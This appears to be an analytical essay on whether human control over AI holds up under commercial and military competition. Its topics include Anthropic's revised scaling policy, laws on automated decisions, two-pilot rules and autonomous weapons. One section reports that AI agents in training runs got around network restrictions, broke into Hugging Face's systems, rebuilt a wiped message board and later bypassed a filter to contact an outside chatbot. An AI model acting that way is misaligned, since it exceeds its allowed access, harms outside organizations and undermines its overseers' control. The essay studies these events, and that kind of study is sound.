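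They therefore want the law to require registration for AI agents that take economically significant actions and to make businesses check the certificates. A business that failed to check could share liability for the harm. A milder version would apply only to areas such as finance, health care and driving. They suggest making access to American customers and computing power conditional on the rules, to address LoPucki's worry that A-corps would move to the most permissive country. This condition seems more promising than trying to control where companies register, but it depends on a few large countries being willing to enforce it.

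The article says it will answer objections about one-time catastrophes, but its replies mostly concern AI systems that behave well until they have enough power to stop behaving well. It argues that A-corps with a stake in trade would have reason to act against a rogue one. This might help against a slow accumulation of power, but it offers little protection against a one-time catastrophe, because an A-corp that no longer needs its money would not be deterred by damages.

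### Compensation or influence

An A-corp with enough money or insurance would meet the standard of outcome accountability reasonably well, but not necessarily the standard of control. The register names a human owner, but she doesn't have to understand what the company's agents can do. Arbel and colleagues expect an A-corp's goals to match those of its AI managers. But they say an owner might withdraw all the money and close the company, so she could at least stop it. If the company were profitable, they think she might instead let the managers spend some of its money on their own goals, as a kind of salary.

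They also discuss the objection that successful A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment. They reply that AI will take over a lot of work with or without A-corps, and that without them the profits might go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people who lose their jobs, or to everyone. People would still vote, and could ban AI from critical sectors or let an A-corp grow only if it had a good record.

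The comparison is fair, and a register would make such policies easier to carry out, because a government can't tax or close a company it can't identify. But the influence in this reply comes from voters and the state, and the A-corp adds only a means of enforcement, so Kulveit and colleagues' doubts about a state that no longer relies on its citizens for revenue still apply. A state that depended on taxes from A-corps would also hesitate to close them, much as Delaware has reason to be careful with the companies that pay its fees.

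## Commercial rivals: what firms and lawmakers kept and dropped

In 2025 and 2026, several companies and governments had to decide whether to keep a standard or weaken it. A leading AI developer made its promise to stop conditional. Britain, the EU and Colorado loosened or postponed rules on automated decisions. Aviation regulators kept the requirement for two pilots in the cockpit, although aircraft manufacturers wanted fewer. The cases differ considerably in who wanted the change and why, and competition was the stated reason in only some of them.

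### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the company's 2023 public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. This is human control in its most basic form, because it sets the conditions under which people at the company will stop training or deploying a model.

In February 2026 the company replaced the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still recommends strict safeguards for the whole industry, but says that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to delay a "highly capable" model in only two situations. (For now, a model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.)

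- *Anthropic is clearly ahead.* If no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will stop waiting if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- *Every competitor is careful.* If all the companies that have or will soon have such models can make a strong case of this kind, Anthropic will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

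Neither situation includes a close race in which at least one rival is careless. In such a race, Anthropic would have to publish its reasons for going ahead, but it has not promised to wait. Waiting would hurt Anthropic most in that race, so its promise now applies mainly where waiting would hurt it little.

Anthropic gives competition as its reason for the change. It argues that if careful developers pause and careless ones don't, the careless ones will set the pace of development and the careful ones will lose the ability to do useful safety research. It adds that this has not happened yet, which means the company weakened its promise before the promise had caused it to lose a lead.

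The argument is reasonable for any one company, but every company can make it. If each of three developers believes the other two won't stop, none of them will, even if all three would prefer a slower race. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, reports a second justification. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. The company could have complied in name only, by never officially declaring that a model had reached the threshold.

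A commenter in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that Anthropic had turned an unconditional commitment into a conditional one, and that it could have written the condition into the policy from the start. The objection is mostly right, but since 2024 a footnote had allowed Anthropic to consider lower safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards.

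The new policy gives more weight to accountability. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a report explaining why it considers the risks of its models justified, and the chief executive and a designated officer must approve it. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals being no safer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company, must also approve the report. According to Anthropic's change log, the trust gained the power in April to request outside reviews of these reports and to approve the reviewers. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has the appendix on competitors.

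Under competitive pressure, Anthropic gave up part of its commitment to stop and agreed to explain itself more often. This fits the incentives, since a report takes some staff time while a pause could make a company lose its competitive position. The reports don't replace the promise, because a reader may learn from them that Anthropic considers the risk high and is going ahead anyway.

### Pauses that nobody had promised

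A few months later, both Anthropic and OpenAI did stop some of their work. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's training runs and cybersecurity tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorized traffic in May but understood what it meant only after an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had been using and wiped their message board. When the tests restarted, the agents built a new board within days.

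OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its test transcripts and eventually found four cases in which its models had entered real organizations' systems without permission. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

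OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. This time it paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the company gave up a release planned for October.

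These pauses are good evidence that people at both companies can still stop work, and will sometimes do so while rivals continue. They are weaker evidence that a standard of control is surviving, because each pause followed an incident, and the first came two months after the earliest warning signs. The old kind of promise was meant to stop work before anything went wrong. The first pause also seems to have cost OpenAI little commercially, since it began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Shelving the October release was probably more expensive.

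Longer pauses would be harder to afford. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by *The Information* that Anthropic agreed to buy up to $517 billion of computing in the eleven months to August 2026. If it paid the full amount evenly over ten years, it would owe about $1 billion a week, whether or not it was training models.

### Evaluators who can look but not stop

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down and promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. An evaluator working inside a company can notice a problem that a published report leaves out, which should make it riskier for the company to give false reasons.

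Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that at most laboratories, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but can't stop anything. That is still true of an outsider who works inside the laboratory and has access to its systems. They want laboratories to start by publishing who has the authority to stop a project, and how long it takes to build a system compared with how long it takes to check it. They chose a first step that doesn't slow the laboratory down, so that the company that goes first loses little. Binding steps would come later, first a contract that lets an outsider stop the work and then a law. They don't explain what would make a company accept a contract that could make it lose a lead over its competitors.

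On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord at the White House. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, so *F* in the survival condition is only the embarrassment of breaking the promise. The accord covers the main American rivals, so none of them should lose much to the others by keeping it, provided each can tell whether the others are complying.

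In early October, the accord was about a week old and the promises about evaluators were less than a month old, so it was too early to judge whether the companies would keep them. The February policy has a longer record. By April, Anthropic had met two of the goals it had set itself, neither of which required it to hold back a model. It had launched ambitious research projects on security and completed an internal report on how its data retention policies affect its safeguards.

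### Three laws on automated decisions

| | Britain, 2025 | EU, 2026 | Colorado, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped or postponed | The general ban on fully automated decisions with significant effects | Duties for high-risk AI, including human oversight | The duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and risk-management programmes |
| Kept | Information, human intervention and the right to contest | Existing data protection rights | Notice, correction of data, and human review in some cases |
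| Who wanted the change | Advocates of deregulation, then the government | Company executives, then the European Commission | Companies and the federal government |
| Main stated reason | Growth and innovation | Late technical standards, and competitiveness | Cost to business, and the risk of losing firms |

The clearest case is Britain, whose version of Article 22 of the GDPR used to allow fully automated decisions with significant effects only in a few situations. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally allows them unless they rely on sensitive data, such as health records. Companies must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Companies therefore have to pay for human review only when someone objects.

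The right to contest nearly disappeared as well. In 2021 a taskforce of three Conservative members of parliament recommended abolishing the whole article, arguing that it was expensive and impractical to run a manual process alongside an automated one. The government held a public consultation and kept the safeguards after most of those who responded on this point opposed abolition. It later promoted its data reforms as worth £10 billion to the economy over ten years, an argument about growth that involves foreign competitors only indirectly.

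The Act counts a decision as fully automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", but it also lets ministers specify by regulation what qualifies as meaningful. If they require very little, a company could avoid even the duty to hear objections by having an employee glance at each file.

The EU postponed the AI Act's standards of human control together instead of choosing between them. Article 14 of the Act requires that people be able to understand a high-risk system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, override it and stop it. The 2026 amendment delayed this article along with duties on risk management, record-keeping and accuracy, by 16 months for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit. People still have a right to contest some fully automated decisions because that right comes from data protection law, which is separate and has its own timetable.

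In July 2025, executives of more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year delay, citing competitiveness. The Commission's more immediate reason was that the technical standards companies needed for compliance were not ready. That is a fair reason, but the delay may still weaken the duties. The California effect relies on companies that already comply with a strict rule to defend it, and while nobody has to comply with Article 14, few companies have spent enough on compliance to want to do so.

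Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law without ever enforcing it. The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but the state postponed it to 30 June. The governor signed the replacement only weeks before that second date, according to Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026). Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers* reports that lawmakers introduced the bill on 1 May and the governor signed it on 14 May.

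Colorado's lawmakers were under several kinds of pressure. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* lists heavy criticism from industry, a federal lawsuit and an executive order by Trump against state AI laws. xAI had filed the lawsuit. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court had temporarily blocked enforcement of the old law on 27 April. The new bill also had broad support from both parties, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. The fear that companies would leave the state was one reason among several, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to competition.

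Colorado's old law would have required companies to manage the risks of their systems and to take steps against discrimination whether or not anyone complained. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) confirms that the general duty to prevent discrimination is gone. The new law, due to take effect in January 2027, applies when software "materially influences" an important decision about a consumer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that xAI's lawsuit could still delay the new law.

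Colorado's AI law lets people who receive an unfavourable decision have wrong data corrected and, in some cases, have a person reconsider the decision. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy organization EPIC, notes that many industries are exempt and that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. A person whose request for review goes unanswered therefore can't sue under it. Colorado kept contestability, but *q* is low for companies that ignore it.

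### Whether control goes first

Britain gave up human review as the general rule but kept people's ability to contest decisions, with human review as a remedy for those who ask for it. Colorado similarly dropped its risk-management duties but kept human review for some people who appeal, which its 2024 law had already offered. The difference in cost would lead us to expect this, because objections are usually far rarer than decisions, so reviewing only the objections costs less.

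Another explanation is political. Voters can easily imagine having no one to complain to, but they don't see a company's risk-management programme. In Britain, responses to a public consultation saved the right to human review. Both explanations predict the same outcome here, so these cases can't show which matters more.

Some laws went the other way. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, which the state's medical association sponsored, added a requirement for human judgment in 2025, and Arizona followed. In October 2026, Britain narrowed contestability by restricting access to its financial ombudsman, but it planned to keep the core of personal answerability by leaving a named senior manager responsible at each bank. "Control goes first" is therefore at best a tendency in laws about automated decisions, and it may not hold when an organized profession wants to keep the decisions for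 its members.

### Two pilots in the cockpit

Airline pilots are such a profession, and EU law still requires two of them on commercial flights in any jet and in any other aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. In 2017 the manufacturers Airbus and Dassault asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to review whether airlines could fly with one pilot, according to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. Airbus expected some of its aircraft to have the necessary technology by 2025 and worked with the airline Cathay Pacific on a plan for smaller crews on long flights.

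The industry argues that very little happens for hours at a time on a long flight, so one pilot could fly the cruise while the other sleeps. Airlines could then operate these flights with fewer pilots, which would save on wages and training and help with a pilot shortage. Supporters also see this as the next step in a long reduction in crew size. In the 1950s, the cockpit held a captain, a co-pilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator.

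EASA commissioned a study with literature reviews, a survey and two experiments in flight simulators. Rutten, Zon and Roelen, who wrote up the results on this more modest plan in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (2025), had to decide whether it would be as safe as keeping two pilots at the controls. They concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate this, for several reasons:

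- *Illness.* In an earlier simulation, a pilot took about 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was incapacitated. Sensors that track the eyes or heart were not accurate enough to match this, especially when the pilot was only partly impaired.
- *Waking up.* A pilot's judgment can be impaired for up to 35 minutes after waking. The experimental procedure barred the woken pilot from decisions for 15 minutes, and most participants had difficulty following even that.
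- *Mistakes.* Pilots constantly check each other's work. In one simulated flight, the pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot came back.
- *Toilets.* Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet breaks on average, while the planned shifts alone lasted up to two and a half hours.

One of the simulator experiments involved few pilots, so its results are only suggestive, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems meant to replace the second pilot, and without those details nobody could show that the systems worked.

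The agency had already moved its decision on smaller crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, 2025). After the study, EASA said that it needed more research and new cockpit technology before it could recommend flying with a single pilot (AIN, *EASA Pauses Its Single-pilot Operations Research*, 2025). EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety* (2026) lists twelve new rulemaking tasks, none of which concerns smaller crews. In September 2026, however, the agency was working towards requirements for AI in specific areas of aviation, and companies demonstrated cockpit systems in Cologne (Ryan, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026).

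### Why the rule held

Pilots' unions opposed the single-pilot concept throughout. Their international federation welcomed EASA's report, saying that "safety cannot be compromised for commercial convenience" (Aviationline, *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*). But union opposition can't fully explain why the concept stalled. American pilots also fought to keep a third person in the cockpit, and they lost in 1981, when a presidential task force found that a crew of two was safe enough.

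The burden of proof probably mattered more. The manufacturers had to show that a smaller crew would be equally safe, so missing evidence counted against them. By contrast, an AI developer under Anthropic's current policy can go ahead without a convincing case that it has contained the risk if it is in a close race with a careless rival.

A second rule, which limits how long pilots may work, also removes most of the gain from breaking the first. Suppose a relief pilot costs $250 an hour on a 12-hour flight with 300 passengers. Flying without her would save $10 a passenger, and airlines worldwide earned only about $7 a passenger in profit in 2025, by their trade association's estimate. If only one airline could do this, it would have a considerable advantage. But Rutten and colleagues assumed that the EU's limits would stay as they are. Under those limits, they expected airlines to pay for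 new equipment, procedures and training without saving a significant amount.

The rule is also easy to check, because an inspector only has to count the pilots, whereas a regulator who wants to know whether an insurer's examiner read a file has to study logs. And because the rule applies to all commercial jets in the EU, an airline that complies has no local competitor flying with one pilot. Airlines also have their own reasons to avoid a crash, since they can lose the aircraft and their passengers' trust and have to pay a great deal in compensation.

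Regulators can count people more easily than they can enforce conditions, as private jets in the United States show. For about 40 years, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let a single pilot fly certain Cessna Citation jets that it had certified for two, as long as operators met extra conditions. It withdrew the exemption in September 2026, effective 29 September (Htin, 2026, *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft*), because of widespread violations of the conditions and fatal accidents (*FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets*, 2026, in German). The change affected about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). These are not airliners, but this is a rare case of human control returning after decades of exemption.

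### No airline without pilots

These cases came to light because a company published a policy, a parliament changed a law, or a regulator commissioned a study. An insurer that quietly cuts its review time from six minutes to four seconds leaves no such public record. The cases are therefore likely to overstate how often organizations lose a standard by openly dropping it, and to miss nominal compliance almost entirely. Most of the cases also had several causes. If xAI had not sued, or if Europe's technical standards had been ready, the same commercial pressure might have led to a different law.

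None of the organizations faced a fully AI-run competitor either. Anthropic's rivals are companies whose executives can still order a pause, and no airline bound by the two-pilot rule has had to compete with one that flies passengers safely and cheaply without pilots. EASA's test is whether a smaller crew is as safe as two pilots, so it would not protect the second pilot from such a competitor for long. Airlines dropped the radio operator, the navigator and the flight engineer once regulators accepted that aircraft could fly safely without them.

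## Rival states: standards without a common enforcer

No regulator can ground a state's air force the way aviation regulators can ground an airline that flies with too few pilots. Only rival states can punish a state for dropping a standard, through sanctions, retaliation or war. Keeping a standard can also be much more dangerous for a state than for an airline, since a state that falls behind may be defeated. And rivals can rarely check whether others are keeping a standard. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they can't detect a software update that removes the need for human approval from ten thousand drones, because the drones look the same afterward.

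### Two games between rivals

Suppose two hostile states have armed drones, and each decides whether a person must approve every strike. In the table, 4 is the best outcome for a state and 1 the worst. State A's number comes first.

| | B keeps human approval | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps human approval | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A drops it | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps approval, A does better by dropping it (4 instead of 3). If B drops it, A still does better by dropping it (2 instead of 1). B faces the same choice, so both drop approval and get 2, although each would get 3 if both kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

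Now suppose the two states are deciding whether a person must approve the launch of nuclear weapons, and both fear an accidental war more than they value a faster launch.

| | B keeps human approval | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps human approval | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A drops it | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now wants to keep approval if B does. Taken at face value, the numbers imply that A should keep it if A is at least 50% confident that B will. If A scored being the only one to keep approval as −7 instead of 1, because it meant defeat, A would need to be at least 90% confident.

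States mainly need reassurance in the second game, but in the first they need a penalty for cheating. If the game repeats, each state can create that penalty by threatening to drop the standard for good if the other does. If the rivalry has a 90% chance of continuing each year, this threat deters a state from cheating as long as its rival would notice within six years, unless the state expects to win the war before then.

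Researchers disagree about whether self-interest drives countries to race to build AI that outperforms people. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the catastrophe they risk. If a disaster would hurt a player equally whoever caused it, that player has little reason to hold back while its rival goes ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could instead lead countries to a moratorium. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that the case for racing assumes another country is racing or likely to. Where self-interest could lead to a moratorium, a government that acts on this assumption without good evidence may cause other countries to race.

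### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams, which could be states, competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of precautions *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them.

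If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, each of the *n* teams chooses

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or full precautions if this is more than 1. The table applies the model's formulas to *µ* = 1, where a team that drops all its precautions can make up for the largest possible gap in capability.

| Risk of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
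|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Enmity between teams always raises the risk, and adding teams usually does too. Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised that information about rivals also raises it. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut precautions.

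This doesn't mean that states should avoid inspecting each other, because "information" in the model means knowledge of how capable the teams are, and nobody in it checks anyone's precautions. States may still refuse inspections for fear of spying, as Davidson conceded.

The model also assumes that a disaster hurts every team equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes instead that developers who skip safety bear the risk themselves, which gives them a reason to be careful. Weapons can harm the army that uses them or other people. An army suffers losses when its drone attacks its own troops, but it may never face consequences when one hits a village abroad.

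### What counts as "appropriate" human judgment

The main U.S. rule on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, but it doesn't require a person to approve each strike. The Congressional Research Service (2026) cites a 2018 government paper that describes "appropriate" as a flexible term. This flexibility is useful to a government that doesn't know what its rivals will do, because the government can reduce the human role without changing the text.

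In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets but did not publish it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a planned move from systems in which people initiate actions to systems in which AI initiates them and people monitor. The doctrine states that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, since the doctrine is about the future. Governments rarely name competition so directly as a reason to give up control.

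In a June memorandum, the president ordered an update of the directive. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary to ask how he would limit the risks if the new version sped up deployment or shortened testing (Gallego 2026). A Senate committee approved a bill that would write the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). But the bill doesn't spell out what that judgment would look like (NOTUS, *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*), so the Pentagon would still be free to redefine it.

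Draft text from the U.S. Senate (2026) is more concrete. It would require a way for people to deactivate a deployed system that behaves illegally or in unintended ways. For a drone in flight, this usually requires a radio link.

### Jamming and the last 500 metres

A small attack drone in Ukraine normally sends video to an operator, who steers it to the target by radio. Both sides work hard to break that link, and jamming often cuts it near the end of the flight, when the drone is low and close to the jammer. Developers on both sides have responded with software that keeps the drone on its target after the link fails. On many drones in the war, AI takes over for the last 500 metres, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026).

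Kateryna Bondar estimated in a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. An army needs almost seven drones per hit at a 15% success rate and 1.3 at 75%. If a drone costs $500 and the extra equipment $200, a hit costs about $3,300 with an ordinary radio-controlled drone and $930 with an automated one. Bondar's figures are rough, but even a much smaller improvement would be hard for an army to refuse while its enemy accepted it, a situation close to the first game.

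The loss of control is limited, because the operator has already chosen the target and a drone flying at 100 km/h covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. During those seconds nobody can call off the attack if a child walks into view, so the drone no longer tracks the operator's reasons. Much more control is lost when a drone searches for its own targets, because no person has looked at what it attacks.

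Jamming doesn't always remove the operator, either. Both armies use drones that trail a long fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't block, so the operator stays in control until impact. The cable is heavy, limits the drone's range and can snag. Jamming therefore puts human control at a disadvantage only where automation is the best replacement for the radio link.

### Geneva, 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In September 2026 their expert group agreed to describe lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) objects that the description could include sensors and computers only loosely connected to a weapon, because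 it depends on what a combination of parts can do. The description would arguably exclude a drone whose operator chose the target before losing contact.

The experts affirmed that complying with international law requires human judgment and control. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on weakening other parts of the text. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that the references to control create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct human control. If Turkey is right, the agreed wording doesn't settle what human control requires.

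UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. In November, the convention's review conference instead gave states two years to develop an instrument and left open whether it would be binding. The UN's disarmament chief still called this a "significant achievement", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Mother Jones reports that nearly 100 countries pushed for binding rules soon, while the United States, Israel and Russia opposed them. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of *Guardian* reporting, reports that Russia led the opposition, while American diplomats sought a compromise but hesitated to accept a binding treaty. Ukraine was among the countries willing to consider a new protocol, despite its own reliance on drones. That fits the first game, in which each side would gain from a rule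 that also bound the other.

The countries that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could write one elsewhere, as states did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. It would bind only the states that joined, and those investing most in the weapons could stay out.

### A supplier that refused

Governments buy much of their AI from companies, which can set their own limits. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. In a public statement on 26 February, Dario Amodei refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. He accepted partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine and said fully autonomous ones might prove critical for national defence, but he objected that current AI systems were not reliable enough. His limit on weapons was therefore conditional, like Anthropic's promise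 to pause, and more reliable AI could remove the reason for it.

A Pentagon spokesman denied that the department wanted weapons that operate without human involvement. The department objected to letting a company decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. The objection has some merit, because voters can replace a government but not Anthropic's chief executive.

The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defense secretary said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that could expose the military to sabotage. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The contract language it published bars the military from using its AI to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI said the clause referred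 to the rules as they stood at the time, so later changes would not weaken it. But the main rule at the time, the 2023 directive, required "appropriate" levels of human judgment, a flexible standard.

Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures because they were probably retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was using Claude in the war with Iran, according to Mother Jones.

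In this case, a government penalized a firm for keeping a standard, and a competitor was ready to take over the work. A supplier's limits are therefore a weak check on a state unless most of the good suppliers insist on the same limits.

### Nuclear launch

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House. The statement provides for no inspections or penalties, but it may hold anyway because it requires neither state to give up much that it wants to keep.

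The decision to launch nuclear weapons almost never arises, so keeping a person responsible for it is very little burden, whereas an army using thousands of drones a day would need approval each time. A mistaken launch is also catastrophic for the state that makes it. Suppose a warning system falsely reports a major attack once every 20 years. Automatic launch would then start a nuclear war every 20 years on average. If officers recognized 99% of the false alarms, that would fall to once every 2,000 years. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a report of incoming American missiles was false.

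Requiring human approval delays a nuclear launch by some minutes. States with missile submarines at sea can accept this delay because the submarines can retaliate even after a surprise attack. A state that feared losing its leaders and weapons before anyone could decide to retaliate would be under more pressure to automate. The Soviet Union had this fear and built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation even if its leaders were dead. But according to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), the Soviets rejected a fully automatic version and left the final step to officers in a bunker.

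Later steps have been less reassuring. In 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and the United States, Russia, Britain and France were among those opposed, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Britain and France had jointly promised in 2022 to keep people in control of actions critical to nuclear decisions, so opposing the resolution doesn't mean wanting machines to launch missiles. But the resolution also covered the surrounding systems, which matter because a president who has a few minutes and sees only what an AI system selects could approve a launch without having much control over it.

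The Senate's defence bill would forbid the American military from letting AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. According to Antena 3, the United States told the Geneva conference in November 2026 that Trump and Xi had discussed human control over autonomous weapons that week. Extending the two countries' nuclear understanding to drones would be far harder, because both would have to give up something useful.

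### Whether clear rules last longest

Better drafting in Geneva could solve much of the problem if clarity made rules survive. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro tested this idea in *Which Norms Matter?* (1997) by comparing limits on submarine warfare, the bombing of cities and poison gas during the Second World War to see whether the most specific, durable and widely accepted rules held best.

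A 1936 protocol set out precisely what a submarine had to do before sinking a merchant ship, including taking the crew to safety. Germany accepted the protocol but abandoned it early in the Second World War. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The rules on bombing were vague, and both sides eventually bombed cities. The ban on gas held on the battlefields of Europe, but Japan used gas in China, which could not retaliate in kind.

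Legro found a better explanation in each military service's culture, meaning its beliefs about the right way to fight. The German navy had built its submarine force to attack trade, while the British navy thought mainly in terms of battleships and kept to the submarine rules longer. Britain's bomber force believed in bombing the enemy's homeland. But most armies saw gas as foreign to their way of fighting and were poorly prepared to use it.

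One criticism is that culture and rules are not independent. Richard Price's *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) emphasizes the stigma attached to gas, which may be part of the reason armies neglected it. If so, the rule had much of its effect before the war, and Legro attributes that effect to culture. He also compared only three kinds of warfare and a few countries, in one war, and fear of retaliation could explain some of the restraint.

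The ban on anti-personnel landmines is a recent case that fits Legro's main finding. The 1997 treaty is clear and had lasted more than 25 years, yet several European countries have withdrawn over threats from Russia (Al-Monitor 2026). Russia never joined it. For AI weapons, Legro's finding suggests looking at what soldiers train to do. Nuclear forces have practised human authorization for decades. Many drone units are only a few years old and were formed in a war where commanders judged them by how many targets they hit.

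### Foreign victims

States have their own reason to keep some control, since no commander wants weapons that ignore orders. The other three standards mostly protect people outside the chain of command, who in war are often foreigners and have no vote on the government that harmed them.

The final text from Geneva weakened answerability. Human Rights Watch reports that it dropped draft requirements that autonomous weapons be traceable and explainable. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross organization that promotes the laws of war, had welcomed both requirements in an August 2026 working paper. Without the records these would require, a government may be unable to find out why its own weapon attacked a house, though it could have the records and keep the reasons secret. Armies could still preserve answerability internally, even if outsiders never hear the answer, because commanders also need to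 know why a weapon failed.

Nobody can appeal against a missile strike before it happens, and courts rarely help afterwards. In 2017 a federal appeals court in Washington dismissed a lawsuit over a drone strike in Yemen that had killed two members of the plaintiffs' family, because it held that courts could not second-guess such a decision by the government. The European Court of Human Rights has offered slightly more. It agreed to hear a case against Germany from a father whose two sons were among the civilians killed in 2009 when a German colonel ordered an airstrike near Kunduz in Afghanistan, but it ruled in 2021 that Germany had investigated the strike adequately.

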